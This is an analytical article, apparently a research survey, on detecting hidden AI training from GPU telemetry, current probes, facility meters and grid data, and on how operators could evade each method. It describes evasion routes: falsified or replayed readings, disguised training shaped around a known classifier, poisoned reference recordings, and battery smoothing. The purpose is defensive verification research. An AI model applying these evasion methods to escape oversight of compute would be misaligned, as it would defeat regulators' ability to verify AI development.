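A disguise slows training because it changes what the chip does. An evader who could falsify the readings would avoid that slowdown. The chip could train at full speed while the monitor received invented readings or genuine ones copied from an earlier period of honest work. The classifier would flag the copied readings about as often as it flags other honest work, which was roughly 3% of the time across the whole corpus. A better classifier wouldn't help, because its input would contain no trace of the training.

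Rahman and Tajdari ran every job themselves, so their experiments didn't involve a machine owner who might falsify the readings. For 49 workloads on a desktop GPU, they also compared the reported power with measurements from a smart plug at the wall. This is a sensible check on the sensor, but it can't show what would happen if an owner tried to make the readings wrong.

### Why a hardware operator is harder to monitor than a tenant

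NVIDIA's *Architecture*, a documentation page for its monitoring tool, shows readings passing from the GPU through the driver, NVML, a management program called DCGM, and finally an agent, which collects the readings and sends them on. Anyone with full administrator rights on the machine controls all of that software. A cloud provider normally has those rights when it monitors a tenant, but when a regulator monitors a hardware operator, the operator under suspicion has them.

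Even against tenants, the protection depends on how the provider rents out its GPUs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement in which the provider assigns a whole physical GPU to the customer's virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares a server with others. The driver then runs inside that virtual machine, so the provider can't poll NVML from outside. It needs another route to the GPU, such as the server's baseboard management controller, a separate small computer for remote maintenance. The problem is worse if the customer rents an entire server and installs the operating system. Rahman and Tajdari assume that tenants don't control the host or the hypervisor, but the protection also requires that the provider can read the GPU without the tenant's cooperation.

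For hardware operators, Rahman and Tajdari say their results depend on three safeguards: a tamper-resistant path from the sensor to the monitor, signed and fresh messages, and verified monitoring software.

### A protected path from the sensor

The monitor has to get its values from a source that the operator can't alter. Rahman and Tajdari suggest reading them in the GPU's firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, or in an enclave, an isolated area that other software can't change. Secure boot would protect the firmware by starting the chip from code that nobody can change and having each stage check the manufacturer's signature on the next before running it.

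This would stop an administrator from changing the readings in the driver or in NVML, because protection would begin before the readings reached either one. Someone could still physically alter the circuit board so that the sensor measured the wrong value.

The H100 already has much of the necessary machinery. NVIDIA has published few details, so Gu and colleagues reconstructed the design by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and the chip and comparing them with NVIDIA's patents. A small security processor starts first and checks NVIDIA's signatures on the firmware. NVIDIA also fixes a unique secret key in each chip's silicon during manufacturing, and only a security processor inside the chip can use it. The chip uses keys derived from this one to sign statements about its identity or state, a process called attestation. An H100 can therefore prove that it is a genuine NVIDIA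 chip running approved firmware.

But this machinery doesn't cover the nine readings. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, write that current commercial GPUs, including the H100, have no trustworthy way to monitor their own use, and that an administrator can reset, forge or suppress the counters on the device. NVIDIA could perhaps fix part of this with new firmware, since the chip already has a key and a processor that can sign with it. Outsiders would find the result hard to check because most of the relevant firmware is secret.

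### Signed and fresh messages

Readings can also change on their way to the regulator. Rahman and Tajdari therefore want the GPU to sign them with a key rooted in the hardware, so that any later change invalidates the signature.

A signature alone doesn't prevent replay, which means resending old readings, because last week's genuine readings still have a valid signature. The usual solution is for the regulator to send an unpredictable number, called a nonce, which the chip must include in the message it signs. An old message can't contain a number the regulator has just chosen.

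The nonce has to change often, though. If the regulator sends one a day, a valid signature shows that the chip signed the message that day, but not when it took each of the 86,400 sets of readings. The chip could instead use a clock or a counter that the operator can't turn back. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists both among the components for chips that can report reliably on their own use.

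Signing also doesn't correct values that were wrong before the chip signed them, so it is only as reliable as the protected path. It doesn't ensure that readings arrive, either. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's security design doesn't guarantee availability, and anyone who controls the host can interrupt service. A regulator therefore needs a rule for missing readings. Ignoring all gaps would let operators hide training by blocking readings, while treating every gap as training would lead to false accusations when a network fails.

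Operators could also run work on chips outside the system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes an attack in which an operator builds a cluster from both compliant chips and chips that lack the required protections. The regulator would then have an incomplete account of the cluster even if every signed reading from the compliant chips were genuine.

The attestation report from NVIDIA's H100 has a hardware-backed signature, and the chip's confidential mode encrypts data moving between the CPU and the GPU. Neither feature signs a series of power or memory readings.

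### Verified monitoring software

If the classifier runs on the operator's machine, the operator could replace it with one that labels everything as inference. Rahman and Tajdari therefore require attestation of the monitoring program, the classifier's weights and the code that computes the features. The hardware calculates and signs a digital fingerprint of the software, and the regulator compares it with the fingerprint of the approved version.

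Recent hardware can check that ordinary software is the approved version. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which an Intel processor signs a fingerprint of the virtual machine and the GPU supplies its own signed report. The GPU releases its encryption keys only after these checks succeed. But the fingerprint covers the software as it was at launch, so if the approved program has a security flaw, someone could later take control of it without changing the fingerprint.

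A regulator could avoid some of this difficulty by running the classifier on its own computers. The operator's site would then need only a small, simple program to send authentic readings. The operator would also find it harder to study the classifier, which matters because the white-box disguises were the hardest to detect on average. But the readings would leave the site, and a company may prefer to send only the verdicts. Running the classifier remotely also wouldn't help in what Rahman and Tajdari call the absolute worst case, in which an evader infiltrates the regulator, plants a compromised classifier and tampers with the monitored hardware.

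The security technology in these examples is called confidential computing. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), NVIDIA made it generally available on the H100 in June 2024 and now also offers it on the H200 and Blackwell chips, with Vera Rubin to follow. It is meant to let customers use a cloud without trusting the provider's software. It encrypts their data in the server's memory and on the way to the GPU, so even an administrator can't read or change it.

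The technology isn't designed to stop every attacker with physical access, however. Gu and colleagues write that NVIDIA's protections don't cover sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe its internal connections. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that designers accepted weaker physical protection in exchange for very low overhead. A 2025 attack called TEE.fail exploited this by intercepting traffic between a server's processor and its memory, and Monfared and colleagues describe it as practical and cheap.

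A cloud customer can accept this risk because the provider guards the building and has little reason to attack its own machines. When a regulator monitors a hardware operator, the operator guards the building and might be cheating, so the regulator can't accept the same risk.

### Hardware designed for monitoring

Closing that gap would require a hardware-enabled mechanism that works even when the chip's owner tries to defeat it. O'Gara and colleagues describe several, drawing on a 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. Chips could report how much computation a training run used, which other chips took part, and where they were. They could also require a valid license to operate.

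A monitor could learn things from a trustworthy count of operations that it can't learn from energy readings. O'Gara and colleagues include secure meters, tamper-proofing and a secure power source among their components. They treat protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open problem and warn that new hardware features take a long time to reach the market.

A more ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie and colleagues proposed in 2025. It would add a processor that monitors the AI chip and checks its work against agreed rules, inside an enclosure that protects against physical tampering. The parties could update the rules without replacing the hardware. The processor could supply all three safeguards that Rahman and Tajdari require and observe far more than nine readings.

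Rahman and Tajdari write that if tamper-resistant hardware such as this were part of a monitor with several layers, "software-level evasion alone could not defeat" it. Their results don't establish that, because white-box LoRA, a software-level disguise, worked even though the readings were genuine. Tamper-resistant hardware would stop an operator from lying about the power draw, but not from running a training job whose true power draw looks like inference. Extra information from the added processor might expose such a job, but nobody has tested that.

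*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes hardware-backed workload certificates, which would rely less on classification. When operators load a job, they declare whether it is training or inference and which parts of memory will hold the weights, the training data and the usage data. The chip's security features help an outsider check that declaration. A direct check on whether the weights change would be much stronger evidence than a pattern in the power draw. But the scheme assumes secure boot that reveals any tampering, and hardware vendors' earlier attempts at such protection had exploitable flaws.

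### Tests that don't rely on the readings

Monfared and colleagues assume that neither the host nor the GPU's own telemetry can be trusted. They built four tests in which a verifier gives the GPU a problem and measures how long it takes to return a correct answer. If the GPU is busy with other work, the answer should arrive late.

| Test | What the GPU has to do | What it is sensitive to | GPU tested |
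|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Guess inputs until one gives a sufficiently low result | Competition for general arithmetic units and memory | T4 |
| Delay function | Compute long chains in which each step needs the previous result | Competition for general arithmetic units | T4 |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply tables of 32,768 by 32,768 numbers | Competition for tensor cores | H100 |
| Memory test | Compute an answer from 60 gigabytes of random data stored on the GPU | Whether those data are still in the GPU's memory | H100 |

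The T4 is an older and much smaller data-center GPU than the H100.

The time needed to solve a hash puzzle depends on luck. If each guess succeeds with probability *p*, the GPU needs 1/*p* guesses on average, but the standard deviation of the solving time is about as large as the average. Averaging over *n* puzzles reduces the relative uncertainty to about 1/√*n*, so the verifier needs 100 puzzles to estimate the GPU's speed to within about 10% and 400 to get within 5%. The delay function's running time is much more predictable, so it needs fewer repetitions.

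The matrix puzzle would be impractical if the verifier had to repeat the multiplication. Multiplying two *N* by *N* tables takes about 2*N*³ operations, or 7 × 10^13 at this size. Monfared and colleagues use Freivalds' algorithm, which multiplies the tables by a random list of numbers and checks that the results agree. One round takes about 6*N*² operations, so their five rounds need about 2,000 times less arithmetic than the full multiplication. A wrong answer has at most a 1 in 2 chance of passing one round and at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five.

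In the tests, language models running on the same GPU delayed the answers, and larger models generally delayed them more. The memory test gave the clearest result, with answers taking more than 350 milliseconds longer when the random data were in the server's ordinary memory than when they were on the GPU. When a 72-billion-parameter model took up too much of the GPU's memory, part of the test data moved off the GPU, and the resulting delay made this detectable.

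These results show that a GPU is in use, but not whether it is training a model. The competing workloads in the experiments were all language-model inference, although Rahman and Tajdari describe the work as a way of detecting training. Training would presumably slow the answers too, so the tests alone couldn't be used to distinguish it from inference. They seem better suited to checking that an operator has left a chip idle as promised.

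Monfared and colleagues also don't set thresholds or measure how often the tests would give false alarms or miss hidden work. They suggest using small rounding differences to confirm which model of GPU produced an answer, but a correct answer might still come from another GPU of the same model.

Unlike NVML polling, the tests also take resources from honest users. In ten-minute trials with a language model running, the three continuous puzzles increased power use, took up memory and noticeably reduced the model's output. The memory test ran only at random intervals of up to two minutes and had almost no effect on power or speed, but its data occupied 60 gigabytes of memory throughout.

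On an 80-gigabyte H100, the memory test leaves 20 gigabytes free. That would rule out full training of a 7-billion-parameter model but perhaps not LoRA fine-tuning, since the model's weights take up only 14 gigabytes. It would also rule out a lot of legitimate inference with larger models, so a data center couldn't keep the test in place on chips it needs for ordinary work.

### Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring system already in use

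NVIDIA already collects telemetry from customers' GPUs through a service now called Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as an optional tool for data-center operators. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA said it would require the tool for neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) based outside the United States. By then the service covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

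The tool is meant to prevent chip smuggling by helping customers verify the identity and location of their GPUs. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* that those records feed audits by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The department also has leverage because it decides who can buy the chips. An executive at one reseller with operations in Malaysia told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that the reseller would adopt the tool if doing so helped its customers get approval.

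NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes displays of utilization, temperature, power and memory use, along with alerts about faults, but no feature that labels a job as training or inference. Someone could feed these values to a classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's if Fleet Intelligence's agent collected them often enough. The operator can adjust the collection interval, and NVIDIA's *Usage* gives an example in which an outside program fetches values from the agent every 60 seconds. At that rate, a 30-second window would contain at most one set of readings.

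The service includes attestation, but only for Blackwell and newer GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*. Attestation therefore doesn't cover the Ampere and Ada Lovelace GPUs that NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes list as later additions to the service.

| GPU generation | Example | Telemetry | Attestation through Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | Yes | No |
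| Ada Lovelace | L40 | Yes | No |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | B200 | Yes | Yes |
| Rubin | Vera Rubin | Yes | Yes |

Of the six data-center GPUs in Rahman and Tajdari's corpus, only the B200 qualifies for Fleet Intelligence's attestation. Hopper chips can produce signed reports in confidential mode, but Fleet Intelligence doesn't use those reports for attestation. Its attestation also doesn't work on systems in confidential mode, so a customer who turns that mode on to protect data loses the integrity check.

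To run the check, the agent collects signed measurements from the GPU, and an NVIDIA server compares them with the values expected for approved firmware. NVIDIA says this happens daily or on demand. A pass shows that the GPU is genuine and that nobody has altered the measured firmware and settings. It doesn't show that the power and memory readings sent between checks are correct, because these come through the driver, NVML and DCGM on the operator's machine, and NVIDIA's documentation describes no hardware signature on them. Since version 1.5, customers can request an inventory report with NVIDIA's digital signature, but the signature confirms only that NVIDIA issued the report, not that the chips' readings were genuine.

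The operator also installs the agent and can stop it or remove it from the service. NVIDIA would probably notice, because the agent sends a regular signal that it is running. False readings from an agent that kept running would be much harder to notice.

Location is easier to verify than workload. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, describes a method that estimates a GPU's position from how long messages take to travel between the customer's system and NVIDIA's servers. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after one millisecond must come from within about 100 kilometers. An operator can add delay to make a chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer, as long as the reply really comes from that chip. According to Voltgrid News, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research group, puts the accuracy at about 20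 miles at best, which could be enough to show which country a chip is in. No comparable physical limit prevents an operator from reporting a false power draw.

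## Checking with measurements taken outside the chip

An operator can falsify telemetry because the readings pass through software it controls. A meter outside the chip avoids this problem if the auditor owns it and nobody can tamper with it. The operator can then change the measurement only by changing how much electricity the machine uses.

### Power at the wall

Rahman and Tajdari took simple measurements of this kind with a smart plug, a cheap meter that sits between a wall socket and an appliance. They collected 13,571 pairs of readings, each with one from the plug and one from NVML, while a desktop computer sat idle and then ran 12 ordinary and 36 disguised workloads.

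When the computer was idle or running ordinary workloads, wall power rose by 0.97 watts for each extra watt that NVML reported. The true figure should be slightly above 1, because a computer's power supply loses some electricity as heat. Individual readings typically missed the fitted line by about 38 watts, but the match is close enough to suggest that the GPU's power sensor is basically sound.

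The power used by the rest of the computer, including the main processor (CPU) and fans, was more revealing. This figure, the wall power minus the GPU's reported power, was 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific workloads. For four families of disguise it was 180 to 230 watts, because these disguises kept the CPU busy while they altered the GPU's readings. NVML covers only the GPU, so it doesn't record this extra activity.

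The smart plug would have helped less than this suggests, because the telemetry classifier already caught three of the four families with heavy CPU use every time, even when it had no examples of them. It caught the fourth, diluted training, 87.3% of the time. Low utilization and feedback-controlled utilization, two of the disguises that most often fooled the classifier, were not among those four families. The smart-plug runs didn't include the white-box disguises.

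A legitimate job can also keep the CPU busy, for example by preparing data. An extra 100 to 160 watts is noticeable on a desktop computer, but it is only about 2% to 3% of the 5,600 watts that eight H100s can draw together. Disguising work on all eight might increase the power draw further.

### One fast signal in place of nine slow ones

Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current drawn by a single GPU with a clamp-on probe called a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop of wound wire that closes around the GPU's power cable. When the current changes, so does its magnetic field, which produces a voltage in the coil proportional to how fast the current is changing. The probe's electronics add up these changes to reconstruct the current. The probe can be fitted without cutting the cable or installing anything on the computer.

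| | Telemetry | Current probe |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | Nine | One |
| Measurements per second | One of each signal | About 10 million |
| Who controls the measurement | The machine's operator, unless special hardware protects the readings | The auditor |
| Memory use | Yes | No |
| Steady level of power | Yes | No |
| Installation | Software | A probe on each GPU's cable |

The probe filters out changes slower than about 34 cycles per second, so it can't measure the steady level of power or add up energy. That rules out using the energy argument, which Rahman and Tajdari consider their strongest long-term defense. A training step that lasts a second still leaves a pattern, because the fast fluctuations in the current grow and shrink as the chip moves from one phase to the next.

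In five seconds, the telemetry monitor collects 45 numbers per GPU and the probe collects about 49 million. At two bytes per measurement, recording the probe's output continuously would produce about 1.7 terabytes per GPU per day. Most of those measurements are unnecessary. Nearly all of the signal's strength lies below 20,000 cycles per second, and when Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate to 38,000 measurements per second, accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6%.

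### Detecting training from the current

Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work on one H200. They recorded each of 17 language models ten times in each of four modes: inference, full fine-tuning, LoRA, and training that processes several batches before each optimizer update. This gave 170 recordings of inference and 510 of training. The other 250 came from 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting and copying data.

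The classifier's 97% accuracy is for sorting recordings into training, inference and non-AI work, with the tested language model left out of the examples used for fitting. Always answering "training" would be right 55% of the time. Gargiulo and Kulp then made another 680 recordings of the same 17 models under four disguises, and tested the classifier on each disguise after fitting it to the other three.

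| Disguise | Detection rate when left out of the examples |
|---|---|
| Less distinct optimizer updates | At least 99% |
| Reduced activity | At least 99% |
| Dilution | At least 99% |
| Diluted LoRA | 48–88% |
| Diluted LoRA, with an extra rule | At least 98% |

The extra rule looks for the optimizer update directly. During the update, the fluctuations in current become weaker and slower, so their strength briefly dips. The rule calculates the depth of the deepest dip as

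1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average / median over the recording)

If the strength is usually 10 units and the lowest average is 4, the depth is 0.6. A perfectly steady signal has a depth of 0. The length of the dip hardly matters. The rule also requires most of the signal in the dip to be at low frequencies, because the dips an idle GPU produces contain mainly high-frequency noise.

The rule relabels a recording from inference to training if the recording's dip passes both tests. Gargiulo and Kulp set the required depth just high enough that the rule relabeled none of their ordinary inference and non-AI recordings, so it couldn't add false alarms on those. When they set the depth using some of the recordings and tested the rule on the rest, it added some false alarms.

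The false-alarm rate could be higher on a real inference server. The recorded inference workloads all imitate prefill, and none generates answers token by token. The current in a server handling varied requests would probably rise and fall more, producing more dips that could trigger false alarms.

It is tempting to compare the 98% with the 42.6% that Rahman and Tajdari report for white-box LoRA, and conclude that a current probe solves the problem. But the tests differ in several ways besides the sensor:

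- Rahman and Tajdari's evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier and shaped the training around its weaknesses. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises are general ways of making training look like inference.
- Gargiulo and Kulp added the dip rule to deal with diluted LoRA, and no evader then tried to defeat the rule. The 48 to 88% is closer to a test of an unexpected disguise.
- Their training programs repeat throughout each five-second recording, so the rule nearly always has an update to find. A monitor watching a real job has no such guarantee.
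- They used one GPU and models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, while the telemetry corpus covers nine GPU models and a wider range of jobs.

A fair comparison would record the same disguised runs with both instruments, but nobody has published one. The probe does show that LoRA's short optimizer update leaves a clear physical trace.

### Checking for declared work instead of training

All of these classifiers need examples of training, preferably including disguised training. Kimpson tested an alternative, called a signature check, that needs none. The operator declares the workloads its chips will run. The verifier records the GPU's current during each one and later flags anything that doesn't match the recordings. An evader has to imitate a particular declared workload, which should be harder than just looking unlike training.

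Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by one H200 NVL, sampled about 200,000 times a second. The declared workloads were a small language model reading prompts, the same model generating tokens, and an idle GPU. The test also included ordinary training, non-AI work and five disguised forms of training. One alternated training with inference, one ran the two together, two altered the timing of training steps, and one limited the power used for training.

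The check uses an isolation forest, which measures how unusual a window is. Each of its 500 trees repeatedly splits the recorded windows into two groups, using a random feature and cut-off each time. A window unlike the others tends to end up alone after fewer splits than one in a dense cluster. Kimpson fitted the forest only to declared work, then set the threshold at the score that 5% of windows in a separate set of declared recordings exceeded.

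The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows in every group of disguises. Kimpson also ran it continuously over a day of recordings in which training episodes of 5 seconds to 4 minutes alternated with inference. Kimpson counted all 188 complete episodes as detected, including 47 that began while an alarm was already on. The check detected the other 141 with a median delay of 3 seconds.

The check raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for about 8.35 of those hours. The language model was generating tokens for only 0.475 hours (28 minutes), with no false alarms. If false alarms occur independently, zero alarms in a period *E* is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3/*E*, at 95% confidence. Here that limit is 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day for a GPU that generates tokens all the time. The actual rate could be far lower, but 28 minutes is too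 short a test to show it.

Under these conditions, an ordinary classifier did nearly as well when Kimpson fitted it to examples from the same GPU. It also detected all 188 episodes, with three false alarms during token generation. The signature check's main advantage is therefore that it needs no examples of forbidden work. There is little evidence so far that it is more accurate.

### When the reference recording is wrong

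The verifier has to record the declared work on the operator's own chips. This creates a new weakness, because the recordings might omit a permitted workload by mistake, or the operator might secretly train while the verifier is recording. Kimpson deliberately spoiled the recordings in several ways and found two kinds of failure. The check could raise alarms on permitted work, which would alert the verifier to a problem, or it could miss training without raising any alarms.

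| Recordings used for the forest | Recordings used for the threshold | Result | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All declared work | Token generation and idle | All 188 episodes detected, one false alarm | None |
| Token generation | Token generation | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
| Token generation | Token generation and idle | All 188 episodes missed, no false alarms | Silent |
| All declared work | Token generation and idle, with some training mixed in | The hardest disguised run missed completely | Silent |

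The difference between the two middle rows comes from the threshold. A forest fitted only to token generation scores an idle GPU as highly unusual. If the threshold recordings contain no idle time, the threshold is 0.569, and the monitor flags idle time constantly. Adding idle time to those recordings raises the threshold to 0.786, which is also above the scores for hidden training, so the monitor flags neither idle time nor hidden training.

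Even a small amount of training in the threshold recordings has the same effect, because the threshold depends on the highest-scoring 5% of windows. If the recordings used to fit the forest include training, the forest instead learns to treat training as normal. When those recordings included a modest share of full fine-tuning, the check stopped flagging a separate full fine-tuning run altogether, though it still flagged LoRA.

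The verifier has to run some known training on the chip and check that the monitor flags it, because the absence of alarms doesn't show that the monitor works. In Kimpson's test, the working monitor flagged 100% of ordinary training windows, while the monitor blinded by idle time flagged 0.17%, so one test run would have exposed the problem.

However, testing the monitor on ordinary training does not reveal some failures. When training was mixed into the threshold recordings, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed every window of a run that trained alongside inference. The verifier therefore needs test runs that resemble the declared work about as closely as a real disguise would. Someone has to imagine and build those disguises, which is part of the problem the signature check was supposed to avoid.

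Kimpson also recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and spread them over several days. In a rough test, a reference recorded over a few minutes of one day led to 29% of token-generation windows from other days being flagged, although the workload was the same. Kimpson compares the problem to verifying nuclear warheads, where inspectors check each warhead against a template and the difficult part is showing that the template is a real warhead.

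### What an undeclared-work alarm means

A signature check can't identify training. In Kimpson's test, its alarm was on for 99.8% of the time that the GPU ran undeclared non-AI work, and that work scored about the same as training. The check also flagged every window of a run that calculated weight updates and then discarded them. An alarm means only that the GPU did something undeclared, which might be a forbidden training run, a software update or a new product.

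This approach suits an agreement that requires operators to declare everything, but it would work poorly for a cloud provider, whose customers constantly run undeclared programs. Even a company that only serves its own models may have dozens of them, with load that changes by the hour, and the verifier would have to record each one. Kimpson's declared work came from a single language model with 168 million parameters, so the study doesn't show how a longer declaration would affect the verifier's work or the accuracy.

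It also covers only one GPU and includes neither diluted LoRA nor an evader who adapts to the check. Such an evader might need to lower the score only slightly to escape detection, since the lowest-scoring window of the hardest disguised run scored 0.658, against a threshold of 0.629. Choosing different windows from the same recordings used to set the threshold could have put it as high as 0.641.

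Other physical signals might provide a wider margin. In a funding request on Manifund, a site where donors fund research and charitable projects, Rahman proposed a test rig that combines several of them, citing spoofed telemetry as the reason. The rig would have six RTX 3090s, consumer GPUs from 2020, monitored by a thermal camera, ordinary and ultrasonic microphones, temperature and magnetic sensors, and a Rogowski coil. The sensors and the electronics to read them would cost about $1,300, compared with $5,400 for the GPUs. Combining signals could make hiding harder, because a disguise that smooths the current may still change the heat or sound. The rig is still only a plan, and results from six consumer GPUs would be weak evidence of how well the method works in a hall full of data-center servers.

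### One meter for a whole facility

Installing a current probe on every GPU would be a large job in a data center with 10,000 chips. A single meter on the building's power supply would be much simpler to install and guard, but it would measure only the combined power of all the machines inside. In their facility-level study, Kimpson and colleagues examine whether training can still be recognized in that total.

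The rhythm of training steps might be even easier to recognize in the combined power draw of a large run than in that of a single GPU. On a single busy A100, it changed the power draw by only a few watts out of about 370, because a lone GPU never has to wait for others. In a large run, thousands of GPUs calculate together and then exchange gradients together. The simulation is based on an assumed drop in power of about 30% during the exchange. Synchronized changes grow in proportion to the number of GPUs, while unrelated fluctuations partly cancel and grow only with the square root of that number. With 10,000 GPUs, the rhythm is therefore 10,000 times as large as with one, and the unrelated fluctuations are only 100 times as large.

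The rhythm isn't perfectly regular, though. Every step has to wait for the slowest GPU, so an overheating chip or a congested network link can change the pace for seconds or hours. A test for one fixed frequency couldn't follow these changes, so Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a tracking method from sonar and searches for gravitational waves.

The tracker divides five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame, it scores every frequency by the natural logarithm of its strength relative to the median, so a frequency about 7.4 times as strong as the median scores 2 points. It then finds the path through the frames with the highest total score, subtracting one point for each small step in frequency between frames. If a signal that scores 2 points moves by one step, following it adds a net 1 point, while staying at the old frequency adds about 0. Random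 fluctuations in inference rarely produce a high-scoring path.

In simulations, a test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, 59% when the rhythm varied by 0.1 cycles per second, and 23% when it varied by 0.4. The tracker detected every run in all three cases.

The choice of meter matters as much as the method. With two readings a second, detection stayed close to 100%, but with one it fell to 33%. A meter that takes many readings can also miss training if each reading is an average over a full second. When a training step lasts about a second, each average covers one full cycle of high and low power, so the readings are nearly the same. Detection was 32% with one-second averages and 94% with half-second averages.

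The tracker also detected every simulated run in which training used a smaller share of the facility's power. This is encouraging, but the training was diluted across a whole building, so the result doesn't show that the meter would detect diluted LoRA on a few chips.

All these results come from simulated power traces. The training model follows published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the simulated inference themselves and haven't compared it with recordings from real servers. If real inference is more rhythmic than they assumed, the false-alarm rate could be well above the 1% they set. They mention several possible causes of such rhythm, including large batches of inference that repeat the same computation. Even an A100's power management produced a slow oscillation whenever its load varied. A verifier could list each building's known oscillations and ignore them, but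 it could then miss training that oscillates at the same frequencies.

A large enough battery system between the chips and the meter could also absorb the swings in power, so that the meter records a flat line. Data centers may install such systems for legitimate reasons, because rapid swings strain the electricity grid. With storage in place, the verifier would need a meter on the chips' side of the storage or on the storage itself, which might mean going back inside the racks.

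### How much hidden work the total energy allows

If a facility had permission to train small models, the tracker would detect those runs too, but it wouldn't show whether a rhythm came from a small permitted run or a large forbidden one. Total energy could at least put an upper bound on how much computing took place. However, the bound Kimpson and colleagues calculated for one A100 in their study of hidden compute still allows hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity.

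Suppose the chip really ran the declared work. At 16-bit precision, each operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. The verifier has to accept the higher figure because the declared work might have needed that much. If it needed only the lower figure, the remaining 1.09 picojoules per declared operation could go to undeclared work. The chip's background power depends on what the chip was doing beforehand, which adds as much as 41.2 watts of uncertainty.

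The cheapest hidden operation they measured took 0.51 picojoules. Dividing the spare energy by that cost, and expressing the result as a share of the chip's capacity, gives

hidden work allowed by energy = 2.14*h* + 0.26

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. The cheapest operations use 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast, so

hidden work allowed by time = 2 × (1 − *h*)

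More declared work leaves more spare energy but less spare time. The two limits are equal when *h* is 0.42, which gives the 116%. The verifier can lower this worst case by learning more:

| What the verifier also knows or assumes | Largest amount of hidden work |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again | 34% |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in two language-model workloads they measured | 7.1% |
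| The chip was active throughout, so its background power wasn't that of a cold chip | 5.9% |

Each row also includes the conditions from the rows above it. The assumption about language-model workloads is partly reasonable, because the hidden operations that used the fewest resources were multiplications by zero, which compute nothing useful. But the assumption is based on only two workloads.

When the verifier runs the declared work again, it has to know what clock speed the operator's chip was using, because clock speed affects the chip's voltage and therefore the energy each operation uses. Without the clock speed, the limit stays near 100% even after the rerun. Kimpson and colleagues consider three ways to learn the speed (signed clock telemetry, clocks locked by policy, and an external sensor that detects the clock's electromagnetic signal) and say that none is ready for use. Signed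 clock telemetry would also bring back the need for trustworthy readings from the chip.

### Looking for undeclared sites on the grid

All of these instruments require the auditor to know where the chips are. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses electricity data from across the United States to look for undeclared chips. This matters because a developer might spread a training run over many sites, each too small to have to register.

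The smallest site in the study has 16 H100s, the registration limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Each GPU and its share of the server use about 1 kilowatt, and cooling adds roughly 60%, bringing the total to about 26 kilowatts. That is as much as 20 average American households use, so Parshall rules out ordinary homes. Such a site would be unusual among businesses because it runs day and night, while most offices and shops use much less power after closing.

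Buildings with a load that steady are rare. In a sample of 796 buildings that used more than 50 kilowatts on average, only 6 had a typical monthly average above 90% of their peak demand. In a national model of the building stock, fewer than 10 of the roughly 492,000 buildings of that size have such a steady load. If the sample's 0.8% applied nationally, there would be about 3,700. Inspectors could visit that many, but the estimates are so far apart that the actual number is very uncertain. Both estimates cover only buildings that use at least twice as much power as the smallest site.

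British Columbia's electricity company has carried out a search on this scale. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers there were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that each site used 20 to 40 kilowatts. The company compared the power flowing into parts of its network with the amount its customers' meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80%. This method depends on stolen power not being metered, so it would not detect an AI developer who paid the bill. The case shows that a utility can find loads of this size, but not that it would recognize one used for AI.

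A site inside a larger business is harder to find because it shares a meter with the rest of the business. Parshall concludes that such sites aren't directly detectable and estimates how many physical inspections it would take to find at least one site in a hidden network with 95% probability. In many scenarios, that number is similar to the roughly 30,000 workplace safety inspections that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration carries out each year, which is a lot of work but feasible for a government.

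*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, is more pessimistic about electricity data. It notes that even a facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and that this alone doesn't distinguish an AI site from other large users. The two papers are compatible because Parshall uses electricity data to choose places to inspect and relies on inspectors to identify the chips. Both approaches need utilities to cooperate, and neither would detect a site that generates its own electricity.

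## Which rules telemetry can and cannot support

Even with genuine readings, a monitor will miss some training and flag some legitimate work. How much these errors matter depends on the rule. A cloud provider that misses one customer's training job may catch the next, but a treaty banning a dangerous kind of model fails if a single government trains such a model undetected. The table compares four proposed uses.

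| Use | Evader | Tolerable miss rate | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening cloud customers | A tenant | Fairly high for large jobs, because billing records limit what a tenant can hide | The provider, then a regulator |
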